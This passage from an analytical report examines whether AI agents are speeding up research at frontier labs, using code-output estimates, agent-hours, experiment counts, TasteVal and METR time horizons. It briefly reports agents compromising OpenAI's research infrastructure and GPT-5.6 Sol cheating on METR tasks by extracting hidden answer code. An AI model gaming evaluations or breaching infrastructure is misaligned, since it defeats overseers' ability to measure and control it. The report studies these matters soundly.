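| 1.83 times as wordy | 4.4 times | 2.09 |
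| Half of it worth a tenth as much | 4.4 times | 2.10 |
| Both | 2.4 times | 1.55 |

The last row matches Greenblatt's best guess for Anthropic, which Redwood Research published in April. He didn't derive his figure this way, so the match is a coincidence, but it shows that his estimate and the eightfold rise can both be right without absurd assumptions.

Nate Rush, Kwa's colleague at METR, made a similar objection to a draft. If AI is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of the code has very little value, Rush wrote, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times and "the argument falls apart". The simple formula would then give an uplift of about 1.6. Rush agreed that a twofold uplift was plausible, but thought Kwa had changed his mind too much because of one metric. He also doubted that Kwa could safely ignore which people the average covers.

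Kwa published the objection in a footnote and kept his estimate. He replied, in effect, that the uplift would fall below two only if wordiness, barely useful code or badly spent time had very large effects and AI helped little with other work. The table suggests the effects need not be so large when they occur together. Kwa's point about other work is stronger, because an uplift of 1.55 from code would rise to 1.77 if AI made everything else 1.3 times as fast.

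### Coding for fun, or for the company

All of this assumes that people spend their time where it adds most to research, but Kwa accepts that they may spend more of it coding with agents because they enjoy it. He expects this problem to grow as agents improve, whereas the wordiness of code should stay closer to a constant factor.

Suppose σ is 1 and the researcher would still get the most done by spending 20 hours a week on coding and 20 on other work, but she now codes for 30 hours because she likes it. She produces eight times as much code in one and a half times the hours, so she codes 5.3 times as fast. She has only 10 hours left for other work, so she does half as much of it. Her uplift is therefore √(8 × 0.5) = 2, while the formula that assumes she divides her time sensibly gives 2.83.

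An economist couldn't see the mistake from her timesheet. If he trusted her judgment, he would conclude from the three quarters of her week she spent on code that code is a good substitute for other work. Kwa's equations would then give a σ of about 1.66 and an uplift of 2.9. One reader raised this objection to the whole argument. Kwa infers from people's choices that code must be valuable, but someone who is sure that code can't replace much research could infer from the same choices that people are spending their time badly.

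The same reader suspected that most of the new code goes into products such as Claude Code. Writing it would make commercial sense but would do little for research. People may also write more code because it is a contribution their colleagues can easily see, even if Anthropic doesn't reward them for it.

Product code matters because the eightfold figure is an average across everyone who merges code. If research and product staff used to write equal amounts, and research staff now write four times as much and product staff twelve times as much, the average is eight. The uplift for research would then be √4, or 2. Kwa acknowledges that research would be speeding up less than his estimate if the gains were concentrated in non-research jobs.

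Another reader, who builds software with agents, said that good product ideas had become the main bottleneck and weren't arriving any faster. If the same is true of research ideas, σ is low and additional code soon loses its value.

### Data that would settle the estimate

Anthropic could resolve much of this from its own records. The most useful number would be the share of time that staff spent coding before agents, because raising the assumed share from 33% to 60% raises the estimated uplift from 2 to about 3.5. Calendars and old commit histories could give a rough estimate of that share, at least for people who were there in 2024.

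The share of time researchers now spend coding would help to determine σ. If it is about the same as before, σ is close to 1. A fall would point to complements. A rise would point to substitutes, or to people coding more than they should, and the company would need to know how the additional code was used to tell which. If most of the new scripts and tools ran once and changed no decision, the extra hours were probably a mistake.

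To measure wordiness, Anthropic could take samples of human and AI code, have a model delete every line it can without changing what the code does, and compare how much of each is left. The reply that proposed this test also suggested separating research code from production code and having models judge how much of each is barely useful. If AI code is much wordier than human code, that might be enough to rule out an uplift above three.

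The company could also sort its code by importance and measure how much time AI saves on each kind. Those measurements would replace Kwa's cube-root assumption, which he chose because it seemed reasonable. Even a small sample would help, since the lopsided case that gives an uplift of 1.5 requires AI to save no time on important code.

Finally, the count should separate researchers from engineers and product staff. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask labs for staff numbers by seniority and role, so that economists can treat researchers and engineers as different inputs. They would also rather measure directly how much research responds to better AI than assume a particular formula for how people, AI and computing power combine to produce better methods. For Kwa's estimate, the equivalent would be to follow a few research teams and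 record how many finished experiments and adopted improvements came with their additional code.

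## Do more agent hours and experiments mean faster research?

Even a perfect count of useful code would leave out the work of running experiments and interpreting the results, which agents now help with too. In September 2026 OpenAI published figures on how long its agents run, how much its researchers use them and how many experiments each person completes. All had risen, but these increases don't necessarily mean faster research, because agent time is an input and some experiments are worth much more than others.

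### What 3.1 agent-workdays means

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time by one agent, so this is roughly one agent running day and night for each researcher. Before June, the agents' total running time was lower than the total hours people worked.

Jungco (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that this figure adds up the running time of all agents, including those that other agents start, and that OpenAI hasn't shown that the extra hours produce a matching amount of research. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, therefore misreads it as more than three days of "research output" for each human day.

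Suppose a researcher asks an agent why a training job crashed. The agent works for two hours and starts five helpers that each spend an hour testing a possible cause. Three find nothing, and the other two find the same faulty setting. The researcher gets one answer, and the log shows seven agent-hours, including the failed and duplicated work. A better model might find the setting in half an hour without helpers. Agent time would fall by more than 90%, even though the researcher would get the answer sooner.

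Usage also varies widely between people, which the average doesn't show. At the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, the median researcher used more than $600 of inference (running trained models) a day by mid-August, and the 90th percentile was over $7,000. Averaged over all researchers, the top tenth's usage alone comes to at least $700 a day per person, more than the median researcher's total. A small group probably accounts for much of the agent time as well. OpenAI found that by June, the heaviest 1% of all staff using Codex on a given day regularly ran more than 60 agent-hours a day.

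Willison (2026) reads OpenAI's chart as showing that the median researcher's daily use rose from about $150 in July to about $600 by late August. His best guess is that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, some of the increase may reflect a higher price per token rather than more work by agents.

Growth in hardware explains little of the rise in agent time. OpenAI's agent time per human workday more than tripled between the end of May and mid-August. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Even the faster rate amounts to less than 40% growth in two and a half months. OpenAI's researchers were evidently handing far more work to agents, which is good evidence of adoption.

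### Work that people have stopped doing

In OpenAI's breakdown of agent tokens by research phase, technical help and run monitoring have grown notably this year, while high-level planning is still minimal. But growth in a category doesn't mean people do less of that work. For example, an agent can produce a lot of tokens by checking a training run every minute for a week, but no person would have done that work.

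The falling number of posts in OpenAI's help channel is better evidence of automation, because answering those questions was work people did for each other. Several of the company's teams also noticed declining attendance in 2026 at office hours where researchers could get help with their experiments. One team stopped holding sessions so that it could spend the time improving its systems.

More reliable infrastructure or a shift to private messages could also reduce the number of questions. But staff elsewhere describe the same change in habits. One Anthropic employee recalled that people used to ask each other for help getting a script to run, and each favor created "a little debt, a little mutual awareness". The employee said that Claude is faster, but that each request to it is a lost chance to work with a colleague.

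When an agent answers a question, it saves time for both the person who would have waited for a reply and the person who would have written it. How much this helps research depends on how they use that time.

### More experiments, or more chips

Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI rose through 2026, and in August reached their highest monthly level since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI notes that the rise coincided with greater use of Codex, but that its available computing power also grew significantly.

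Growth in computing power could explain much of the increase in experiments per person. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, the company would have had about nine times as much in August 2026 as in January 2025. Much of that computing power serves customers, and more people now share the rest. Still, unless the number of people running experiments grew as fast as the computing power for research, each of them could run more experiments without any help from AI.

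The number of experiments a person completes depends on three quantities, all of which a lab can get from its scheduling software:

experiments per person = chip-hours available per person × share of those hours in use ÷ chip-hours per experiment

In this invented example, the number of experiments doubles for three different reasons.

| | Chip-hours available per person per week | Share in use | Chip-hours per experiment | Experiments per person |
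|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 40% | 40 | 10 |
| The lab buys more chips | 2,000 | 40% | 40 | 20 |
| Experiments shrink | 1,000 | 40% | 20 | 20 |
| AI removes labor | 1,000 | 80% | 40 | 20 |

In the last row, researchers used to leave chips idle because they couldn't set up experiments fast enough, and agents now set them up. Automation is clearly the cause only in this row, but the number of experiments is the same in all three.

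Real records would show several causes at once. Suppose each person now completes 30 experiments a week instead of 10. The lab has twice as many chip-hours per person, the share in use has risen from 40% to 50%, and the average experiment has shrunk from 40 chip-hours to about 33. These changes multiply the number of experiments by 2, 1.25 and 1.2, which together give the threefold increase. The additional chips account for a doubling, so AI can be responsible for at most the remaining 1.5-fold increase.

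Research may speed up less than the number of experiments grows, because experiments can shrink for good or bad reasons. An agent might make the training code more efficient, so that the same test needs fewer chip-hours. It might also run many tests on tiny models because they are easy to launch, even if the results don't hold for large ones. The distinction matters most at a lab whose chips are always busy, because faster staff there can run more experiments only by using fewer chip-hours on each.

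A new chip does more computation per hour than an old one, so the lab has to convert hours on both to a common standard. It also has to decide whether a test of twenty settings is one experiment or twenty. If people used to group the settings into one job and agents launch each as a separate job, the number of experiments rises twentyfold without any additional research.

### How much an agent gets from each chip-hour

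Research can speed up without more experiments if the experiments are better chosen. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks, including selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The tested model designed each experiment and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the experiment code and ran it on a single H100, a widely used AI chip. Each attempt was limited to 40 chip-hours.

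Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each task with the same coding agent and budget. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt on each task became the baseline.

Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so the comparison uses the final score of the weaker one. If an expert finishes with that score after 40 chip-hours and a model reaches it after 20, the model's compute multiplier is 40 ÷ 20, or 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average multiplier, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for human attempts, mostly because of the experts' pay. The comparison favored the experts, because Jaffe and Sherburn compared the average of the model's six attempts at each task with the best human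 attempt.

A multiplier of 2.3 has the same effect as a chip 2.3 times as fast, at least on tasks like these. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores relative to the experts', regardless of chip-hours used, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Newer models reach a good result much sooner, but the results they achieve with all the available chip-hours are improving far more slowly. The multiplier's growth therefore exaggerates how fast a lab's results would improve if it always used all of its computing power.

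A lab's count of training runs can rise without any measurable gain, as one of the paper's side experiments shows. Opus 4.8 started about three times as many runs when it both designed the experiments and wrote the code as when it had to work through the separate coding agent. The chip budget was the same, and the multiplier was 0.80 when Opus did both jobs and 0.84 when the work was split, a difference well within the margin of error.

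Better judgment could reduce the number of experiments, since an agent that can predict a result doesn't need to run the test. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from each experiment's description and the results of earlier ones. The best models' accuracy was about halfway between that of a naive guess that each score would equal the previous one and the best accuracy that random variation allows.

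Some evidence suggests that more thinking by agents can also improve research, with diminishing returns. In another test, Claude Opus 5.0 had to write at least 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle while an experiment ran. It began predicting results in advance and setting conditions for stopping a run early. Its compute efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, though the uncertainty interval for that gain includes zero, and the total cost rose by 53%.

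Agents also use chips that could run experiments. At the $2.50 per chip-hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume, the median OpenAI researcher's $600 a day of agent use would rent an H100 for 240 hours, enough for six complete TasteVal attempts. OpenAI's cost is presumably lower than the prices it charges customers, but the heaviest users' agents still take up a substantial amount of compute that could go to experiments.

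TasteVal's tasks are easier to judge than most research at a frontier lab. They need only one chip, and scoring usually takes less than ten minutes. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method, so the models had to build their own measures of progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant. The experts had been able to see their scores, so 0.54 is probably too low as a comparison with experts who couldn't.

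The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest experts measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored any gain smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. If agents at a lab also rarely repeat runs, some of the additional experiments will lead researchers to pursue improvements that don't exist.

Neither the experts' submissions nor any of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained an invented component, meaning one with no precedent in the literature. Most of the experts combined known methods, as the better model attempts did. The result is better evidence of what a set problem with 40 chip-hours of compute requires than of whether AI can have new ideas.

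### Choosing the next step

TasteVal gives the model a problem, so it doesn't test whether a model can decide what is worth investigating. Anthropic came somewhat closer to testing this with sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing. The company picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better.

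Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. Mythos Preview reached 64% in April 2026. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of about eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic chose moments at which its researchers had gone wrong, so the 64% doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgment than they do. On another 127 moments, at which the researcher's move was already strong, models beat it only about 20% of the time. Assuming both rates apply to Mythos Preview, it would win half of all comparisons only if the researchers went wrong in about 68% of their decisions (0.64 × 0.68 + 0.20 × 0.32 = 0.5), which would be a surprisingly high error rate for professionals.

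Both results are harder to interpret because the judge had access to the outcome of the human's choice, while no one had tried the model's suggestion. An untested suggestion can look good if the human's choice led to a detour, or weak if it succeeded. The most useful practical finding may be that a model can offer a good alternative when a researcher is stuck, provided that the researcher can recognize being stuck.

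Models do less well on larger choices. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models write research proposals from the literature available in 2025 and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but were far behind on concrete approaches. Such choices are also hard to score, because experts disagree about them. Anthropic built its TASTE benchmark by recording which proposal experienced researchers preferred in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. It estimates that other researchers would share those preferences only 77% of the time.

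Both tests reward agreement with people, so a model with a better idea than anyone else's would lose points. TasteVal avoids this problem because its scores depend on what happened when someone ran the experiment. That is a good reason to trust its result more, though TasteVal tests a narrower skill.

### More ideas than anyone can test

If agents produce ideas faster than a lab can test them, someone has to choose which to test from a larger pool. Scientists outside AI already report that untested ideas are piling up. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average and that they spent most of that time on more research. Yet Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. About 44% said their main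 bottleneck had moved to a later stage, such as physical experiments or data collection.

A team's backlog of untested ideas can grow even as its research gets faster. Suppose a team used to have ten ideas a month and test eight. With AI it has twenty and tests twelve. The backlog now grows by eight a month instead of two, even though the team is testing 50% more ideas. Whether it also discovers more depends on how good the ideas are and which ones it picks. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the survey hadn't examined the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth considering. About half of the scientists surveyed said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work.

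Checking AI output uses up some of the time AI saves. In one survey, 46% of scientists who save time with AI said they spend more than a quarter of that time verifying what it produced. The survey recruited people through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and it relies on people's own estimates of the time they save.

AI researchers have an advantage over biologists because they can test most of their ideas on a computer. Gamble reports Codreanu's view that such fields can complete the whole research cycle digitally, but that computing power, data and good benchmarks still limit them. Anthropic's staff now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. The number of ideas is therefore a poor sign of acceleration there, and generating ideas faster would add little unless Claude also got better at discarding the bad ones.

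### When chips move to other work

OpenAI's experiments changed in the summer of 2026, when restrictions suddenly kept it from doing the work it most wanted to do. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter controls. Computing power for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted. Until August 6, most of the computing power that Astra-class models still received went to testing the new safety and security measures, so the amount they received was a poor guide to how much capabilities research was going on.

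The further restrictions on Astra on August 7 had a different effect, because researchers could move their chips to other models. The percentages OpenAI published imply that Astra-class models had about a quarter of the reinforcement-learning allocation just before that date. For every 100 chips allocated before the restrictions, the number used for Astra-class models fell from about 25 to about 10, while the number used for other models rose from about 75 to about 87. Total allocation fell by only about 2%.

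Experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August. The restrictions may have contributed to it, if researchers used chips intended for a few large Astra runs to run many small experiments on other models. In that case, the record would be a sign of disruption as much as of progress, but OpenAI hasn't published the size of its experiments, so this explanation is only a possibility.

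The restrictions may still have made the research less valuable, even though the total stayed nearly constant. Researchers had presumably allocated chips to Astra because they expected to learn the most there, so the work that replaced it was their second choice. The allocation figures rule out a collapse in research activity, but the loss of value could have been anywhere from trivial to large. To estimate it, OpenAI would have to compare what its teams learned from the replacement experiments with what they had expected to learn from Astra.

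## What do task-completion time horizons show about work inside a lab?

Agent hours and experiment counts can rise even if agents do the work badly. The best-known measure of what agents can complete is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Horizons have grown from a few minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to more than ten hours in 2026, and several forecasts of automated AI research rely on that trend. But inside OpenAI, agents working without help finish slightly under half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, even though public models' horizons on METR's tasks passed that length in 2025.

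### How METR measures a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a method that starts with timing people. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who average about five years' experience, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if two people succeed, in 45 and 80 minutes, the length is √(45 × 80), or 60 minutes. If METR has no reliable human time for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or a time from its own quality checks.

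METR then gives an AI agent the same tasks, usually with six attempts at each. Software scores every attempt, and reviewers look for attempts that cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a human, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. In this invented example, an agent makes 20 attempts at tasks of each length.

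| Human time | Successes | Observed rate | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 19 | 95% | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 15 | 75% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 11 | 55% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 4 | 20% | 20% |
| 16 hours | 1 | 5% | 6% |

The best fit puts the 50% horizon, *h*, at about one hour and β at about 1. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), or about 15 minutes, so a user who wants the agent to succeed four times in five would have to give it tasks a quarter as long.

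A 50% success rate can hide large differences between tasks. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and examined its results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them and always failed on another third, so trying again could have helped only with the rest.

### The trend

In March 2025, METR first estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It later enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and estimated the trend again. Both estimates show faster growth in recent years.

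| Period | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, larger suite | Growth per year, larger suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The 2019 figure for the larger suite uses the original estimates for the oldest models. The two suites share most of their tasks, yet switching suites alone raised the estimated growth since 2024 from about tenfold a year to seventeenfold. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

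A separate set of tasks shows horizons growing at a similar pace, but the horizons themselves are much longer. *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems and has a language model predict how many hours a person would need for each. It puts Claude Opus 4.6 at 37.7 hours (95% confidence interval 21.6 to 62.4), about three times METR's estimate, and GPT-4 at 24 minutes, about seven times METR's. Its doubling time is 4.8 months, compared with 4.3 months for METR's since 2023. The similar doubling times are some reason to trust the pace, but saying that a model "has a 12-hour horizon" means little without specifying the tasks used to measure it.

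### Where the scale runs out

METR considers time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable. Only five of its 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder. Of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, METR had human completion times for only five and estimated the rest.

| Model | 50% horizon, hours | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 | 2.0 to 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5.3 | 2.8 to 12.2 |
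| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (measured by May 2026) | At least 16 | Beyond the reliable range |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026), cheating counts as failure | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts discarded | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counts as success | Over 270 | Not given |

The first two rows predate a correction in March 2026 that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The last three rows are all for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) caught cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR usually counts such attempts as failures, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours, but it doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

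The horizon also depends on the analysis. Alexander Barry of METR tested this on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon in March 2026, at 12 hours. When he changed the data so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell to nine hours, even though its record was now strictly better. The model had occasionally failed very easy tasks, and fitting those failures had made the curve slope more gently, which lengthened the horizon.

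Barry also tried leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, and the horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of that drop came from a few public tasks about optimizing machine-learning code, on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. Errors in the estimated task lengths also matter, because the tasks with the longest estimates are probably shorter than estimated. Correcting for this might lower the horizon by about 30%, though Barry couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut. He thinks the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than any decision about the analysis.

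In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. METR's tests of newer models have since relied on smaller sets of hard tasks. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. The results were consistent with the existing trend. On a more open-ended research task, however, Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on.

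METR (2026) used just five tasks to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 in September. One was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Five tasks are enough to compare models on those tasks, but too few to support a curve like METR's.

In November, METR published a new version of its chart, with tasks far longer than the old ones and some more open-ended work. In the title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgment than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For instance, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations,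 and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Longer tasks can extend the old scale, but they don't make judgment easier to measure, because software can't easily score the quality of a research decision.

### Why a horizon is not a speed-up

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 12 hours, not to how long an agent runs or how much time it saves. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people do. The human times come from people who are new to the task, whom METR compares to new hires or freelancers. A lab's own researcher already knows the code and what the team tried last month, so she may finish a "12-hour" task much sooner.

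METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work. Each comes with complete instructions, and software can score the result. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when the scoring considers the whole result.

Code that passes tests may still be unusable. METR's *Notes* summarize a study of code changes that recent agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source software. The projects' maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests. If the same proportion applied to METR's own tasks, an agent would produce mergeable code about a quarter of the time on tasks at its 50% horizon. METR notes that feedback or better prompting, which engineers normally provide when they use agents, could improve the result.

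Somebody has to find out which attempts failed. Suppose a task takes eight hours by hand. A researcher spends two hours instructing an agent and checking its work, and if it fails she does the task herself. At a 50% success rate, she spends six hours on average (2 + 0.5 × 8), so she works 1.33 times as fast. More generally, if *p* is the success rate and *c* is the time for instructions and checking as a share of the time by hand, then

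speed-up = 1 / (*c* + 1 − *p*).

| Success rate | *c* = 10% | *c* = 25% | *c* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 95% | 6.7 | 3.3 | 1.8 |

The same 50% success rate can mean a useful saving or none. The formula assumes that she catches every failure and that failed attempts are worthless. Missed failures would reduce the true gain, and partly useful attempts would increase it.

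AI researcher Daniel Paleka makes the converse point that AI can accelerate a lab while being poor at autonomous research. For example, suppose a 40-hour project consists of 30 one-hour jobs and 10 hours of decisions. An agent has a 90% chance of completing each job correctly, and the researcher needs six minutes per job to instruct it and check the result. She spends three hours instructing and checking, and another three redoing the three jobs that fail. With the 10 hours of decisions, which she still makes herself, the project takes her 16 hours instead of 40, a 2.5-fold speed-up. Without her checks and corrections, the agent would get all 30 jobs right only about 4% of the time (0.9^30), even if every decision were made for it.

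The example assumes that she can divide the project neatly and catch errors quickly, which is often the hard part of research. But it shows how a model that fails METR's longest tasks can still make a research team much faster.

### Success on a lab's own tasks

Labs can measure how often agents succeed at the work staff delegate to them. In September, OpenAI reported that its agents' success rates had generally increased from January to July across several ranges of task length. But researchers had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

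Even if the agents had succeeded on every task of four to eight hours, they would have finished fewer than half of them without an intervention. The task length at which they succeeded half the time without help was therefore under four hours, while METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, under its usual rule, was 11.3 hours. The lower figure understates what the agents could do alone, because researchers may step in when they change their minds or see a quicker route, and the agents might have succeeded anyway.

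OpenAI published a follow-up in November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by then, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. The average success rate across such different tasks depends heavily on how many of each kind researchers delegate.

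Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* sorts coding tasks by how open-ended they are. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points, reaching 76% in May 2026. That rate isn't comparable with OpenAI's 46%, because an open-ended request can take ten minutes or a week, and a success rate alone doesn't show how much an engineer helped.

Both companies use AI models to judge success. These models can check thousands of sessions, far more than people could, but they may mistake a plausible result for a correct one. In METR's November tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring such arguments differs from checking code, but the result is a reason for caution about open-ended work.

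OpenAI also leaves out tasks whose outcome was unclear. If 60 of 100 tasks have a clear outcome and 45 of those succeed, the reported success rate is 75%. If only 15 of the other 40 succeeded, the true rate is 60%. Unclear outcomes are probably most common in the research that is hardest to automate.

OpenAI's researchers increasingly delegate longer and higher-level work to agents, which can hide improvement in the agents. For example, agents could get better at both easy and hard tasks while their overall success rate falls, because a larger share of their tasks are hard.

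| | Easy tasks | Success | Hard tasks | Success | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 80 | 80% | 20 | 20% | 68% |
| July | 40 | 90% | 60 | 40% | 60% |

Sorting tasks by length, as OpenAI does, removes much of this effect, but tasks of the same length can still become harder. The bias can also run the other way. Success rises even if the model stays the same when people learn to write better instructions and stop delegating the kinds of work that agents keep getting wrong.

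### Fixed tests

A lab can avoid these shifts by giving every new model the same task. Anthropic asks each model to speed up code that trains a small language model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

The test measures skill at one kind of engineering, and the improvement is too large for any plausible scoring error to explain. The result doesn't mean that Mythos Preview would make Anthropic's real training runs 52 times as fast, because engineers have already removed most of the waste from code that costs millions of dollars to run. Optimization also suits agents particularly well, as Barry's results for Opus 4.6 suggest.

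In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. Staff graded the results by hand against what they would expect from an employee, and no model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two had nearly the same score on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks.

Two Claude models matched a contractor's work in analyzing a data center. On research tasks, though, the models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble identifying which findings mattered. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is another reason to doubt success rates from AI judges.

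An average score of 82%, with no task meeting the standard, fits Paleka's argument well. A mostly finished draft can save an employee hours, even if she could never send it out as it is. Epoch AI studies AI rather than training frontier models, so the scores may not apply to a lab, but its tasks require the kind of judgment that METR's older suite mostly leaves out.

### Do horizons lead or lag?

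Published horizons lag behind the models that labs use internally. METR needs at least one to two weeks to run an evaluation. Its list of horizons, updated in May 2026, lacked several recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. METR recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2, then unreleased, on September 23 and published them on November 9 (METR, 2026). If horizons double every 89 to 131 days, they grow by 28% to 44% in those 47 days. The full delay is longer, because Anthropic had the model for some time before METR tested it.

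On a lab's real work, though, time horizons are much longer than the tasks agents can do alone. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares 80% horizons based on METR's chart with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, he finds that the METR-based horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best models as of September 1, he gets a METR-based horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times his central estimate of about 12 minutes for OpenAI.

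Those ratios are shaky. For the long horizons in the comparison, Naam used estimates converted from scores on Epoch AI's index to METR's scale, not METR's own measurements. The 80% level is also very sensitive to requests nobody could fulfill, an objection he discusses. If 15% of researchers' requests were impossible, the 80% horizon would shorten by three quarters on a curve with β at 1, but the 50% horizon would shorten by only 30%.

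The 50% level gives a safer comparison. In the November figures, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. METR had estimated horizons of two hours for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, and 3.6 hours for GPT-5, from that August. By this measure, horizons were more than a year ahead of what agents did without help inside the lab. Some of that gap comes from differences in how long the tasks are assumed to take people. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the codebase, a two-hour task there might take one of METR's newcomers five hours. METR's estimates didn't reach five hours until Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the lead would then be about a year.

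So a new time horizon trails what a lab's models can already do on tidy tasks by a few months, and precedes what they will do alone on the lab's research by perhaps a year. Agents can save a lot of time while people still guide them, so neither date marks when research speeds up. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Anthropic judged the model "far from substituting" for its research scientists and engineers. Yet the same model chose experiments more efficiently than the best human experts in TasteVal.

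## Has AI progress itself sped up, and was AI the cause?

If AI makes researchers faster, a lab should eventually produce better models faster. Merged code, agent hours and experiments can all increase without that happening, so the real test is research output, meaning the capabilities of new models and better methods behind them. This evidence takes the longest to arrive, because an idea reaches a released model only after experiments, training and testing.

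The delay makes a real speed-up look small at first. Suppose a lab's models gain one point a month on an index of capabilities. On January 1, better agents double the pace at which the lab finds improvements, but each improvement takes four months to reach a tested model. The index rises at the old pace until May, then by two points a month. By July it has gained eight points instead of six, a speed-up of only a third. If each score is uncertain by two points, the speed-up might not be detectable.

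### The first acceleration

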